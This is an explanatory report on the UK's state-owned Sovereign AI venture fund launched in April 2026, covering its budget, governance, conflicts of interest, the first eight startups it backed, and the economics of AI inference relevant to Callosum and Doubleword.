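# The first startups backed by the UK's Sovereign AI fund, April 2026

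## The launch on 16 April 2026 and the fund behind it

Sovereign AI is a state-owned British venture fund that invests in young artificial intelligence (AI) companies in the United Kingdom. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, launched it on 16 April 2026 with a budget of £500 million and named the first seven companies it would back. The fund bought shares in one, Callosum, and the other six received free time on publicly funded supercomputers. An eighth company, Ineffable Intelligence, followed on 27 April. Official texts also call the fund the Sovereign AI Unit or the Sovereign AI Fund.

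### The launch and the case for a fund

The launch took place in the evening at the London headquarters of Wayve, which develops software for self-driving cars. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government’s £500m sovereign AI fund bids to commercialise research* (2026), Wayve began as two engineers with a smartphone on the roof of a Renault Twizy, a tiny electric car, and is now worth £6.6 billion. The government wants more companies like Wayve that grow large and keep their head office in Britain. But much of Wayve's funding came from abroad, including $1 billion in 2024 from Nvidia, SoftBank and Microsoft.

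Kendall (2026), in *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, argued for the fund by saying that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". A taker buys its AI from foreign companies, which set the price, decide who may use it and for what, and keep the profits, while a maker has some say over the technology and a share of what it earns. Kendall linked the argument to prosperity and national security.

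The government also worries about British companies that move abroad or are sold as they grow. In the launch press release, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, Kendall's department wrote of world-class ideas that leave the country "as soon as they begin to succeed". The fund's strategy statement, *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), lists DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, and Arm, the Cambridge chip designer, as successes, but adds that British companies have too often had to raise capital abroad. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and SoftBank, a Japanese group, bought Arm in 2016. The fund concentrates on five areas where it thinks British companies can lead, and does not aim to make Britain self-sufficient in AI.

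Money does not look scarce overall. British AI startups raised £6 billion in venture capital in 2025, according to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains with new £500 million startup funding*. The fund's £500 million is about a twelfth of that. ITPro has also reported that a third of AI startup leaders were considering moving their headquarters out of the UK because of a lack of capital and talent. The government argues more narrowly that too many firms fail to turn research breakthroughs into large-scale commercial success.

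The fund's design only partly answers that complaint. It invests up to £10 million at a time, usually in early-stage companies, so a company that needs several hundred million pounds will still have to find most of it elsewhere. The fund argues that early help ties a company to Britain and draws in private investors. This is plausible, but it depends on what founders do years later, when they receive larger offers.

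### What a venture fund does

A venture fund buys shares in companies that are too young and risky for an ordinary bank loan. Suppose investors agree that a startup is worth £40 million and put in £10 million. The company is then worth £50 million, and the new investors own a fifth of it. A growing company usually raises money several times, in "rounds", and each new round reduces the percentage that earlier investors hold unless they buy more shares.

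Investors mostly get their money back by selling those shares, either when a bigger company buys the startup or after it lists on a stock exchange. Many of the companies in a typical fund return little or nothing, and a few large successes have to cover the losses. A state fund that works this way should expect to lose money on many of its investments even if it does well overall.

James Wise, who chairs Sovereign AI, wrote in a February 2026 post quoted by Computer Weekly that "the taxpayer should be rewarded for taking a risk". The fund's objectives also include growing and "anchoring" important AI companies in the UK and bringing in private capital, according to *Sovereign AI Fund*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026). Earning a return can conflict with anchoring companies in the UK. The best price for the fund's shares may one day come from a foreign buyer, and such a sale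 could undo the anchoring that justified the investment.

### Origin, leadership and the department responsible

The idea comes from the January 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government. Clifford recommended a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, that would work with private companies to increase Britain's stake in the most advanced AI. The unit existed by September 2025, when Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, answered a parliamentary question about it. Narayan (2025), in *Sovereign AI Unit*, put its backing at up to £500 million, due from April 2026. When he answered, the unit had already put £8 million into OpenBind, a drug discovery consortium. Its spending therefore began before the April launch, though Callosum was its first equity investment.

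In September 2025 Narayan expected the investments to go through the British Business Bank, the state's development bank, but by May 2026 they were going through British Technology Investments Ltd, a company the government already owned. Narayan told Parliament that an independent investment committee takes the "vast majority" of decisions and that the company's board may decide exceptional cases. He did not say what makes a case exceptional. Kendall had promised at the launch that the committee would choose "free from political interference", and the structure is largely consistent with that promise.

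Wise, who chairs the public fund, remains a partner at the private venture capital firm Balderton, as ITPro noted. Joséphine Kant was head of ventures at the launch. By November 2026 her title was investment partner, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Other staff were to come from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models for dangers.

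Kendall's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology oversaw the fund at its launch. Andy Burnham broke up that department after becoming prime minister in July 2026, and Kendall left the government, as *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) records. Narayan, who attends cabinet as Minister for AI, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade are now responsible for the fund. The government's page on *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP* lists Sovereign AI in his portfolio at the department.

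### How far the £500 million goes

On the night of the launch, the department also announced a £282 million offer to support research and development (R&D) at AI startups. It did not say whether this money comes out of the £500 million. If it does, £218 million remains for buying shares, enough for 21 investments at the fund's £10 million maximum. If the money is separate, the fund can make 50 such investments, and the two sums total £782 million.

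Official statements point both ways on whether the £500 million is only for investment or also covers Sovereign AI's other support. Narayan (2026), answering another question in March, described a venture fund "backed by £500 million to invest" in British AI companies, which sounds like money for shares. Sovereign AI's web page *Offer Beyond Investment* says that its grants programme "sits alongside our fund", and Wise had written in February that Sovereign AI was "not a grant-making institution". But Narayan's answer of September 2025 applied the £500 million to the whole unit, whose tools he said included help with procurement, data and computing as well as investment. The launch press release likewise applied the figure to the whole "national effort" and called the £282 million part of Sovereign AI's own offer. None of this wording is precise enough to settle the question; a grants programme,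 for instance, can sit alongside a fund and still draw on the same budget.

Part of the £282 million is for grants for resources that many AI companies could use, starting with datasets and automated laboratories. According to Sovereign AI's notice for applicants, the first round opened at 6pm on the day of the launch with £9 million available in awards of £1 million to £9 million, so a single award could have used up the whole amount. Subject to approval, spending on these grants may rise to £160 million over four years.

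Another part of the R&D offer is probably a procurement scheme. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) describes how public bodies pay companies to develop AI systems for particular problems, with the companies keeping the intellectual property. The first four competitions opened on 31 August 2026 and covered the health service, defence, computing efficiency, and the security of AI agents. The grants and the procurement scheme together come to at most £260 million, £22 million short of the £282 million. This suggests that they make up most of the R&D offer, although the announcements do not add them up in this way.

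Later figures do little to clarify the fund's budget. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £60 million for the fund to invest directly in companies. That would bring the total to £560 million, but by December Sovereign AI's home page listed the fund's size as "£600M+", with no source given for the rest. The launch press release also does not specify which budget pays for the supercomputer time, which it valued at tens of millions of pounds over the year. A cautious reading treats £500 million as the headline budget at the launch and leaves open how much of it can be spent on shares.

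### What the first eight build

Readers need some AI vocabulary to follow what the companies do. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends more on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, than on rules written by a programmer. Training sets those numbers. In a common version, a computer gives the model a passage of text with the next word missing, measures how far off the model's prediction is, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve it. The computer repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

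A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The data need not be text, and Prima Mente and Twig Bio, two of the first eight startups, work with biological data. Inference means running a trained model to get answers. A developer pays for training before anyone can use the model and for inference every time someone uses it, so the total cost of inference for a popular model can exceed the cost of training it.

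Both jobs consist largely of huge amounts of simple arithmetic, much of which can be done at the same time. This suits the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed for drawing images, because it does thousands of small calculations at once. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one chip. The fund offers each startup up to 1 million GPU hours, enough to keep 1,000 chips busy for about six weeks. The hours come from the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the UK's publicly funded network of AI supercomputers, which includes Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge.

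Several of the companies build systems that take actions as well as answer questions. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as editing a program, running it and fixing the errors. A world model predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good outcomes.

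In the table, an equity investment means the fund bought shares, and a compute allocation means the startup received free supercomputer time without giving the state any shares. Kendall told the audience at Wayve that the fund had already made a second equity investment, which she did not name. The announcement about Ineffable Intelligence came eleven days later.

| Company | Date announced | Form of support | What it builds |
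|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | 16 April 2026 | Equity investment | Software that makes different AI chips work together |
| Doubleword | 16 April 2026 | Compute allocation | Software for cheaper inference on customers' own systems |
| Prima Mente | 16 April 2026 | Compute allocation | Biological foundation models for studying brain diseases |
| Twig Bio | 16 April 2026 | Compute allocation | A foundation model for designing industrial microbes |
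| Cosine | 16 April 2026 | Compute allocation | Coding agents for defence and regulated industries |
| Odyssey | 16 April 2026 | Compute allocation | World models that learn from sights, sounds and words |
| Cursive | 16 April 2026 | Compute allocation | Agents that keep learning from real-world use |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 27 April 2026 | Equity investment | Systems that learn from experience through reinforcement learning |

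## What "backed" means: equity, supercomputer time and first refusal

The government counts all eight companies as backed, but the public owns part of only two, Callosum and Ineffable Intelligence. The other six received supercomputer time, and the public owns no share of them. Five of those six agreed to give the fund a first chance to invest when they next raise money.

Official sources often blur the difference between taking equity in a startup and giving it supercomputer time. Sovereign AI's *Frequently asked questions* has separate entries for a "Portfolio Company" and a "compute recipient", but its *Our first investments* (2026) covers all seven launch companies. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* also uses "portfolio" for startups that use the university's machine. A startup's inclusion in the "portfolio" therefore doesn't prove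 that the state owns any of it.

### Equity investment

A typical equity investment is about £1 million to £10 million, according to the UK government's 27 April press release about Ineffable, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*.

Other sources give different figures. Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”*, a report on the launch, gave a range of £5 million to £10 million. Wise gave the same range in a video interview quoted by the startup news site 150sec, adding "Sometimes a bit more, sometimes a bit less". 150sec also took a figure of up to £20 million from the fund's website, and Boardwave (2026), a network for software executives, called £20 million a cap. The fund's home page, Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*, has given a range of £1 million to £10 million in its visible text while giving £1 million to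 £20 million in the hidden description that search engines read.

These numbers are consistent if Wise described the usual cheque for a seed or Series A round (a startup's first two substantial fundraisings), the government gave a wider normal range, and £20 million is a ceiling for unusual cases. That is a guess, and the £20 million could equally be left over from an earlier plan. Either way, £10 million looks like the top of the normal range, not a strict limit.

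Wise also expected to invest directly in 40 to 50 companies. If the whole £500 million went on shares, the average would be £10 million to £12.5 million per company, at or above the top of the normal range. These figures make more sense if the fund keeps money back for its companies' later rounds, as venture funds commonly do, or if some of the £500 million pays for other things. If only £218 million is available for shares, the average falls to about £5 million. By July the fund had become more cautious, and its spokesperson Michael Gaffney said in EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026) that it would be wrong to set a target for the number of companies.

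Gaffney said companies go through a structured assessment of their technical merit, commercial potential and strategic relevance to UK priorities. At the launch, Wise put more weight on the commercial part, saying that a company must have the potential to be "a huge commercial success". He also said the fund invests "on commercial terms", which normally means paying the same price for the same rights as private investors in the round. Boardwave compared the taxpayer to a limited partner. In a private venture fund, limited partners supply most of the money and take most of the profit, but professional managers choose the companies.

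On paper, an investment committee decides which companies get money. In an answer to Parliament on 22 May 2026, Narayan said that the fund's managing partner would chair the committee and that the board of British Technology Investments would delegate authority to it up to a limit he did not state. The committee would report every month to that board and to a separate strategy board. Ministers would set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk.

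Narayan's answer is weaker evidence about the first two investments, because the fund had already announced them and the answer describes the arrangements in the future tense. Kendall did say on 16 April that an investment committee was making its own decisions. But the fund had not yet announced a managing partner, so someone else presumably chaired the committee.

The fund has not published what it paid for either stake. The government said on 27 April that such figures are commercially sensitive and that most venture funds keep them private. In August 2026, Callosum raised $100 million from investors including the fund (Dina, 2026, *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper*). Bloomberg described the fund's contribution as "significant", according to *Callosum Raises a $100 Million Seed Led by Atomico* (2026), an article on the investment site HedgeCo. Callosum did not disclose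 the size of the fund's contribution or the company's valuation, both of which outsiders need to work out how much of the company the public owns.

The argument from commercial sensitivity has some merit, since a startup does not want every future investor to know what the last one paid. But British companies have to report new share issues, including the number of shares and the price, to Companies House, the public register. Some of this information is therefore likely to come out anyway, which weakens the case for the fund's silence once a deal is complete.

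### Supercomputer time

The fund invited applications for supercomputer time in March 2026, according to 150sec. Startups filled in a form describing their project and how much computing they needed. If the fund liked the idea, the startup went through onboarding and compliance checks with UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research. The government named the winners on 16 April, so the first round probably took less than seven weeks.

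Eligible companies had to show that they do substantial AI research and development in the UK. The fund then applied four tests, which Sovereign AI lists on its page for applicants. One was strategic relevance to the UK's own capability, for which the fund named six priority areas: computing efficiency, next-generation models, health and life sciences, scientific discovery, trust and assurance, and systems with both civilian and military uses. The others included technical quality, which covers the ambition of the research, and scaling potential, meaning whether the company has a route to becoming much larger.

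The last test, material compute need, has the most bearing on value for money. According to *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, the fund sends computing power to areas where access to it is "the binding constraint on progress". Free hours only save money for a company that would otherwise have rented the same chips commercially, but they let a company that could not have afforded the chips run experiments that would not otherwise have happened. The government has not published its assessments, so it is hard to tell which of these applies to each of the six startups.

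The government called the process an open and competitive call. It did not say how many companies applied, so it is unclear how selective the process was in choosing the six winners. It said the fund was talking to around 30 more firms about access. At the launch it promised to consider applications on a rolling basis, though the fund's website later listed the round as closed.

*Our first investments* says "This is not a grant programme" and calls it "targeted infrastructure deployment" instead. But Yang Li, a co-founder of Cosine, one of the six recipients, called his company's allocation "the AIRR grant" in the government's own launch press release. Li's word seems more accurate, because the company receives something valuable, does not pay it back and hands over no shares. An allocation differs from an ordinary grant mainly in the right of first refusal, which did not come with every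 award.

Sovereign AI can both buy shares in a startup and award it computing time. It said its support for Ineffable would include capital and access to the supercomputers.

### What the hours are worth

The fund awarded the six companies a total of over 3 million GPU hours and estimated their value at £14 million. That is about £4.67 an hour or slightly less. The average award was about half a million hours, but the fund published only the total, so one company may have received far more than another.

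The University of Bristol says the companies' hours run on Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 graphics processors. Dividing each award's hours by that number gives the time it would occupy the whole machine.

| Award | GPU hours | Value at £4.67 an hour | Time on the whole of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the six companies | 500,000 | £2.3 million | 3.8 days |
| Maximum for one startup | 1 million | £4.7 million | 7.6 days |
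| All six together | 3 million | £14 million | 23 days |

So an average award is worth about as much as one of the fund's smaller equity investments. That is useful to a young company but modest for the largest AI laboratories. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported using about 2.8 million GPU hours on chips of a similar generation to train its V3 model in 2024. The six British companies together received roughly enough for one training run of that size.

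Rental prices from 2025 suggest that £14 million, or £4.67 an hour, is on the high side. Specialist cloud companies commonly rented out Nvidia's H100, a close relative of the processors in Isambard-AI, for about $2 to $4 an hour, or roughly £1.50 to £3. The same 3 million hours would cost £6 million at £2 an hour and £9 million at £3. The biggest cloud companies often charged more. This is only a rough check on a valuation made in 2026, because rental prices change quickly and depend on the length of the contract, the speed of the links between chips and the amount of technical help.

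The cost of the machine also suggests that the £14 million is probably much more than the state spent to provide the hours. Isambard-AI is a £225 million facility. At £4.67 per GPU hour, a year's use of all its processors would be worth about £223 million, nearly the machine's whole price. Spread over an assumed life of five years, £225 million comes to about 94p per GPU hour, before electricity and staff. The £14 million is better read as an estimate of what the companies would have paid a commercial supplier, at a fairly generous price.

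The startups' hours still leave less computing time for the academic researchers who share the AI Research Resource. The reduction is small for the first six companies, about 6% of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year, but it would grow quickly if the other firms in discussions succeeded. Thirty awards of average size would total 15 million hours, or nearly four months of the entire machine.

### Right of first refusal

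A right of first refusal gives the fund the first chance to invest when a company next raises money. In an invented example, a startup called Fenland has used its free GPU hours to build a promising model. Private investors value the company at £32 million and offer to put in £8 million. Before Fenland can accept, it has to offer the fund a place in the round on the same terms.

If the agreement covers a quarter of the round, the fund can pay £2 million for 5% of a company now worth £40 million, and the private investors put in the other £6 million. If the fund declines, they put in the full £8 million. The agreement does not require the fund to invest or Fenland to raise money.

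The fund gets no discount on its 5% for having supplied the computing time, and may even pay more because of it. If Fenland would have been worth only £20 million without its new model, £2 million in the same £8 million round would have bought about 7%. The public would have paid for part of Fenland's success, then paid a higher share price to own some of it. A warrant, which lets the holder buy shares later at a price agreed today, would avoid this problem. Founders would like it less because they would give up more of their company.

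The right is most useful when a startup is in demand, because popular startups turn investors away and a guaranteed place in the round is worth having even at full price. If a startup is struggling, any investor can get in and the right adds nothing. The public captures value only if the company raises more money, the fund chooses to invest and the shares then go up. The launch press release overstated this when it claimed that these agreements ensure "the public captures value from the deployment of national resources".

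The right of first refusal also has a drawback for the company, since private investors may be less willing to spend weeks negotiating a deal if the fund can take part of it at the end. How much this matters depends on how large a share the fund can claim and how quickly it must decide, but the government has not published either term. Kendall spoke of companies' "next round", which suggests that the right covers only one fundraising.

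Kendall said the fund had signed five of these agreements. Quantum Zeitgeist's *UK Launches £500M AI Fund, Backs First 7 Startups* named the five companies as Prima Mente, Doubleword, Cosine, Cursive and Odyssey, which leaves out only Twig Bio. Quantum Zeitgeist, a technology news site, is not a strong source. The article also lists all seven launch companies as receiving computing time, whereas the government listed six.

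Kendall's speech supports part of the list. She said the five included companies working on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, on defence and security, and on agents that learn continuously from real-world use. Those descriptions fit Prima Mente, Cosine and Cursive, but not Twig Bio, which designs industrial microbes. The evidence for Doubleword and Odyssey is thinner, but the list is probably right.

The fund does not seem to have used any of these rights in its first few months. On 3 August 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) put the fund's total at 11 companies, five of them equity investments. The other six are the original compute recipients. If the fund had bought shares in one of those six, that company would have been in both groups and the total would have been lower. It is unclear whether the fund has used a right since then. The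 rights only apply when a company raises money, so an unused right is not a sign of failure.

### Visas and legal fees

The fund also helps companies hire from abroad. At the launch, the government promised every company receiving investment a visa decision within one working day and an initial ten free visas for research staff. *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, also described an offer of up to ten funded visas for each portfolio company.

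The later rules are somewhat wider. A company can claim back the cost of visas once the fund has completed an equity investment in it. Some companies that receive other support, such as computing time, can also claim if they meet further strategic criteria. The scheme covers application fees, the surcharge migrants pay towards the health service, the charge employers pay for sponsoring skilled workers, and the extra fee for a fast decision. These sums are small next to an equity investment, but a company with a dozen employees may value the faster decision as much as the money.

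Kendall also offered to pay the legal fees of any startup that wants to "flip" into a UK limited company. In a flip, a new British company takes over the foreign parent, and shareholders swap their shares for shares in the British one. The obvious candidates are founders who first registered in the United States to please American investors.

### From seven companies to eight

Ineffable, the eighth company, was the fund's second equity investment, which Kendall had mentioned at the launch without naming, so the fund had not found and approved a new company in the eleven days between the announcements. Kendall described Ineffable as the fund's second direct investment "in just a couple of months", a period that began well before the launch.

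The total of eight excludes OpenBind, the drug discovery consortium that the unit had funded earlier. The government did not explain why, but the likely reason is that OpenBind is a joint research project, not a startup in which the fund could buy shares. The total also doesn't show how much the state committed, which includes money the British Business Bank invested in Ineffable alongside the fund.

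### How quickly the fund decides, and how much it discloses

At the launch, Wise responded to some venture capitalists' predictions that a state fund would be slow. He said the fund had recently heard that a company was raising money, met the founders on Monday, did due diligence on Tuesday, decided on Wednesday and took them out to celebrate on Thursday. Due diligence is the checks an investor makes before committing money, usually on a company's accounts, contracts, technology and ownership.

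Wise did not name the company, and he borrowed the run of days from a Craig David song for comic effect, so this isn't reliable as an exact timetable. After a decision, lawyers also still have to draw up the documents before the deal is complete. Speed matters, though, because a promising startup can fill a funding round within days, and an investor that needs three months for approval will mostly be left with companies that others have turned down.

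A day of checking can miss problems, and how much that matters depends on the fund's role in the round. If another investor is leading, that investor has normally done detailed checks already, and the fund can reasonably rely on them. If the fund is leading, other investors may rely on the fund. Tech.eu reported that it plays both roles. Wise did not say which role the fund played here, so his story shows that it can move quickly but not that it was careful.

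150sec made the opposite complaint, that a fund spending taxpayers' money should be more open about how it chooses companies. It argued that the launch gave little insight into the fund's decisions, and so little accountability. The article is hostile to the government's economic policy in general and calls the fund a vanity project, but this criticism is partly right. The fund published its tests for awarding computing time, but not how each company scored, why it preferred one to another, or what it paid for shares. *State capital meets supercomputing*, written by the law firm Bristows in April 2026, also found it unclear what terms the fund would seek from companies, including any commitment to keep research in Britain.

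Commercial sensitivity is reasonable grounds for keeping a share price private while a round is open, but a weak reason to withhold the number of GPU hours each company received, because the fund gives the hours away and has no price to negotiate. The number of applicants isn't sensitive either, and the fund could publish both figures without harming any company.

### Conflicts of interest

The fund's two most senior figures come from private venture capital because the government wanted people who know how to choose startups. Their background also means they may have a financial interest in companies that seek money from the fund.

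Wise is still a partner at Balderton, which invests in European startups. The fund could buy shares in a company that Balderton already part-owns, which would tend to raise the value of Balderton's stake, or it could back a competitor. The usual remedy is recusal, in which the person with the interest takes no part in the decision. This works reasonably well for a single investment but less well when the conflict is over information, because the fund learns early which AI startups are about to raise money, and its rights of first refusal guarantee that it will hear from five of them. Wise also promised at the launch to introduce the fund's companies to "the best investors in the world" when they need larger rounds, and Balderton would be a natural candidate. These risks come with the arrangement and are not evidence that Wise has done anything improper.

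London Tech Week's speaker profile, *James Wise*, names seven companies that he has worked with, including GoCardless, Depop and Writer. None of the seven is among the first eight startups. Balderton may still have invested in one of the eight, because the profile lists only a selection of Wise's companies and doesn't cover those that other Balderton partners look after.

Suzanne Ashman became managing partner in May 2026 after a decade in venture capital. She had been a general partner at LocalGlobe and Latitude, two funds in the investment group Phoenix Court. Her father-in-law is the former Labour prime minister Tony Blair, and an MP asked whether political connections had played a part in her appointment. In June Narayan told Parliament that Ashman was the strongest of more than 60 candidates in a five-stage competition and that ministers had no say in the outcome.

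Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) states that Ashman takes no part in decisions that may involve a real or perceived conflict with her personal or financial interests, and that she agreed the safeguards with the department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. It does not list those interests, though a fuller declaration would have followed existing practice. The UK government published much more about the chair of the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), including his directorships and his post at a venture firm. When Matt Clifford became the prime minister's adviser on AI, the government published conditions that required him to declare the interests of close family members as well as his own.

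Williamson (2026) reported in *Revealed*, published by the news site The Nerve on 4 December, that the department had refused a freedom of information request because of the cost, then mistakenly attached Ashman's private declaration to its reply. The declaration, dated 10 November, lists "carried interest" in 17 investment vehicles that LocalGlobe and Latitude set up. Carried interest is a share of a fund's profits that goes to its managers, who can keep it after they leave. Using company filings, Williamson linked three of the 17 vehicles to CuspAI and OLIX, two companies that Sovereign AI has backed. If either company grows and LocalGlobe or Latitude sells its shares at a profit, Ashman may receive part of the gain. Williamson also reported that Ashman had invested her own money directly in a third company in which Sovereign AI holds shares.

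Williamson does not allege wrongdoing. Such interests are common among people who have worked in venture capital, and the recusal rule exists to deal with them. But outsiders cannot check whether the rule works. They would need to know which interests Ashman holds, which decisions she stayed out of and who chaired the committee in her place.

CuspAI and OLIX joined the fund's portfolio after the first eight companies. Williamson was looking for companies in which Sovereign AI had invested, and she connected only CuspAI and OLIX to LocalGlobe and Latitude. This suggests that neither LocalGlobe nor Latitude held shares in Callosum or Ineffable. It is weaker evidence about the six compute recipients, because the fund had not invested in them. Ashman was also appointed after the fund had chosen all eight, so her interests matter mainly for later decisions about them, such as whether to use a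 right of first refusal.

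## Callosum and Doubleword: making AI cheaper to run

Callosum and Doubleword both sell software that lowers the cost of inference. Callosum divides the work among different models and kinds of chip. Doubleword gets more output from each chip, mainly by handling many requests together and compressing the models. The potential savings are large because a chip that answers one person at a time leaves most of its capacity unused.

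### Why inference costs what it does

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them together, and prefill is limited by how fast the chip does arithmetic. In the second, called decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip has to read the model's weights (its parameters) from memory. This takes much longer than the arithmetic, so memory speed limits how fast decode runs.

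A model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 70 GB. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 GB of memory and reads 3.35 TB a second from it, enough to go through the whole model about 48 times a second. A single user therefore gets at most 48 tokens a second, one for each pass, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes at least 21 seconds. At its peak speed, the chip can process a 1,000-token prompt in about 0.07 seconds. While it generates an answer for one user, its arithmetic units are busy less than 1% of the time.

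Batching uses those idle units by having the chip read each weight once and apply it to the next token of many answers. The number of answers depends on how much memory is left, because each conversation needs a cache of intermediate results, which saves the model from reprocessing the whole text for every token. In a model built like Meta's Llama 70B, the cache for 2,000 tokens takes about a third of a gigabyte at one byte per value. Thirty such conversations fill the 10 GB that the weights leave free.

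The table assumes a rental price of $3 an hour, the middle of the 2025 range for an H100.

| Users served at once | Tokens a second for each user | Tokens a second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | $17.50 |
| 10 | 46 | 457 | $1.82 |
| 30 | 42 | 1,258 | $0.66 |

With 30 users, the cost per token falls by a factor of 26, and each user loses only about an eighth of the speed. Real systems fall short of these upper limits, and a provider gets near them only if enough requests arrive at once. A company that buys its own chip and uses it only occasionally pays a cost per token closer to the one in the first row.

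### Why mix chips, and why it is hard

Reading prompts and writing answers put different demands on a chip, so one design is unlikely to be the best at both. Some chips keep the model in very fast memory built into the processor. Nvidia sells a rack of 256 such chips, the Groq 3 LPX, with 128 GB of this memory and a combined reading speed of 40,000 TB a second. Each chip reads its memory about 47 times as fast as an H100 does, but it holds only half a gigabyte, so the 70 GB model would occupy 140 of them. Using that many chips to read prompts is expensive, and their memory speed matters little for that task, so Nvidia pairs the rack with ordinary GPUs, which read the prompt and do part of the writing.

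Amazon's cloud business, AWS, similarly combines its own Trainium processors with those of Cerebras, an American company whose chips are each the size of a silicon wafer. Techzine's *Cerebras partnership breathes new life into AWS Trainium* described this as the first such combination in production, and noted earlier research that split prefill and decode between GPUs from different vendors.

Splitting the work creates overheads that a uniform cluster avoids, and one of them is the time spent moving data. The chip that processes the prompt has to send its cache to the chip that generates the answer. For a prompt of 100,000 tokens, which a coding agent can easily reach, the cache in the example above would be about 16 GB, and sending it over a fast network link of 400 gigabits a second would take a third of a second. For a short question, the delay is negligible.

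Scheduling is harder to fix with better equipment. Suppose a company buys a mix of chips suited to long documents and short answers, and its customers then start asking for long answers. The chips that read prompts will sit idle while jobs queue for the chips that generate answers, and the company pays for both. A uniform cluster avoids this mismatch because any chip can take any job.

Programmers usually tune AI programs for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own tools, and that code does not run directly on chips from AMD, Amazon or Cerebras. Chips also differ in the number formats they handle well, so one chip's cache may need converting before another can use it, and the same model can produce slightly different output on different chips.

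### What Callosum built

According to SiliconANGLE's *AI workload optimization startup Callosum raises $100M* (2026), Callosum's product, Tailored Inference, first breaks each job into steps, sending simple steps to cheap models and difficult ones to the most capable. It then places each model on the chip that runs it most efficiently. A hypothetical agent that pays invoices might use a small model to copy out the amounts and a large one to decide whether an invoice looks fraudulent. AI Engineer's *Scaling the Next Paradigm of Heterogeneous Intelligence* (2026) explains that the customer can set limits on cost, energy and speed.

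Callosum's founders, Danyal Akarca and Jascha Achterberg, have backgrounds in neuroscience and met during their PhDs at Cambridge around 2019. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they and three colleagues placed the units of small artificial neural networks in an imaginary three-dimensional space and penalised long connections during training. The networks still learned a simple decision task and developed several features found in brains, including clusters of closely connected units.

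The founders conclude from their work that intelligence comes from many specialised parts, and that AI should likewise combine different models and chips. Akarca criticised the big laboratories' bet on a single model in an interview for *Startup aiming to break Nvidia's strangehold on AI data center workloads* (Kahn, 2026), saying, "We think that's wrong and our work proves this." That claim is too strong, because the 2023 experiment was about wiring costs in small networks and doesn't show whether a data centre with several kinds of chip is cheaper to run than one with a single kind.

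Callosum raised its first $10.25 million in February 2026. The round was led by Plural, a European venture fund whose partner Ian Hogarth was the first chair of the government's AI Safety Institute. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, gave a separate grant and took no shares. Sovereign AI bought equity next, though perhaps later than the April launch implied. AlbionVC's *Callosum raises $100m seed round to build the Intelligent Systems layer* quotes Narayan as saying that the fund announced "plans to invest" in April, and describes the August funding round as making the commitment official.

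Callosum launched the first parts of Tailored Inference alongside that round, on 20 August. These are application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's program send work to Callosum over the internet. At launch the service supported chips from more than half a dozen companies, including Cerebras. Other partners include Rebellions of South Korea and Axelera of the Netherlands. Callosum is also a founding member of ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab, where it is integrating equipment that uses light to move and process data.

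Accounts differ on how far the business has got. AlbionVC, one of the investors, said the platform was already in production, and AI Engineer lists uses in cybersecurity, finance and enterprise automation. But Lunden (2026), in *Callosum raises $100M to build an alternative to winner-takes-all in AI*, found it unclear whether the product had launched commercially. Lunden also noted that the partners included no AI model companies, though Achterberg expected them to join later, and that some of the hardware partners had yet to release a product. Callosum probably had a few early customers in August and was only starting to sell more widely.

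### Testing Callosum's results

Callosum and its backers have published several sets of results. One comes from DCVC, an American venture firm that joined the August round.

| Published | Task | Compared with | Speed | Cost | Quality | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Complex tasks, such as automated computer use | The same work on identical chips | 7 times as fast | 75% lower | Twice the accuracy | Kahn |
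| August 2026 | Agents' work in financial services | One frontier model on GPUs | 4 times as fast | 70% lower | Task success up 10% | AlbionVC |
| August 2026 | Some inference tasks | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.7 times as fast | No figure | Better output | SiliconANGLE |
| August 2026 | One match-up, using Llama 70B on a Cerebras chip | ChatGPT 5 on an Nvidia GB200 | 5 times as fast | 80% lower | Same accuracy | DCVC |

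All of these figures come from Callosum or its investors. Norrsken VC's *Building the intelligence system for the next era of AI* (2026) repeats the financial services result in nearly the same words as AlbionVC, so the two count as one source. *Callosum Raises a $100 Million Seed Led by Atomico* notes that the result is not a third-party benchmark. The announcements don't state how many tasks Callosum ran or how it judged success. "Up 10%" could mean a rise from 50% to 60% or from 50% to 55%.

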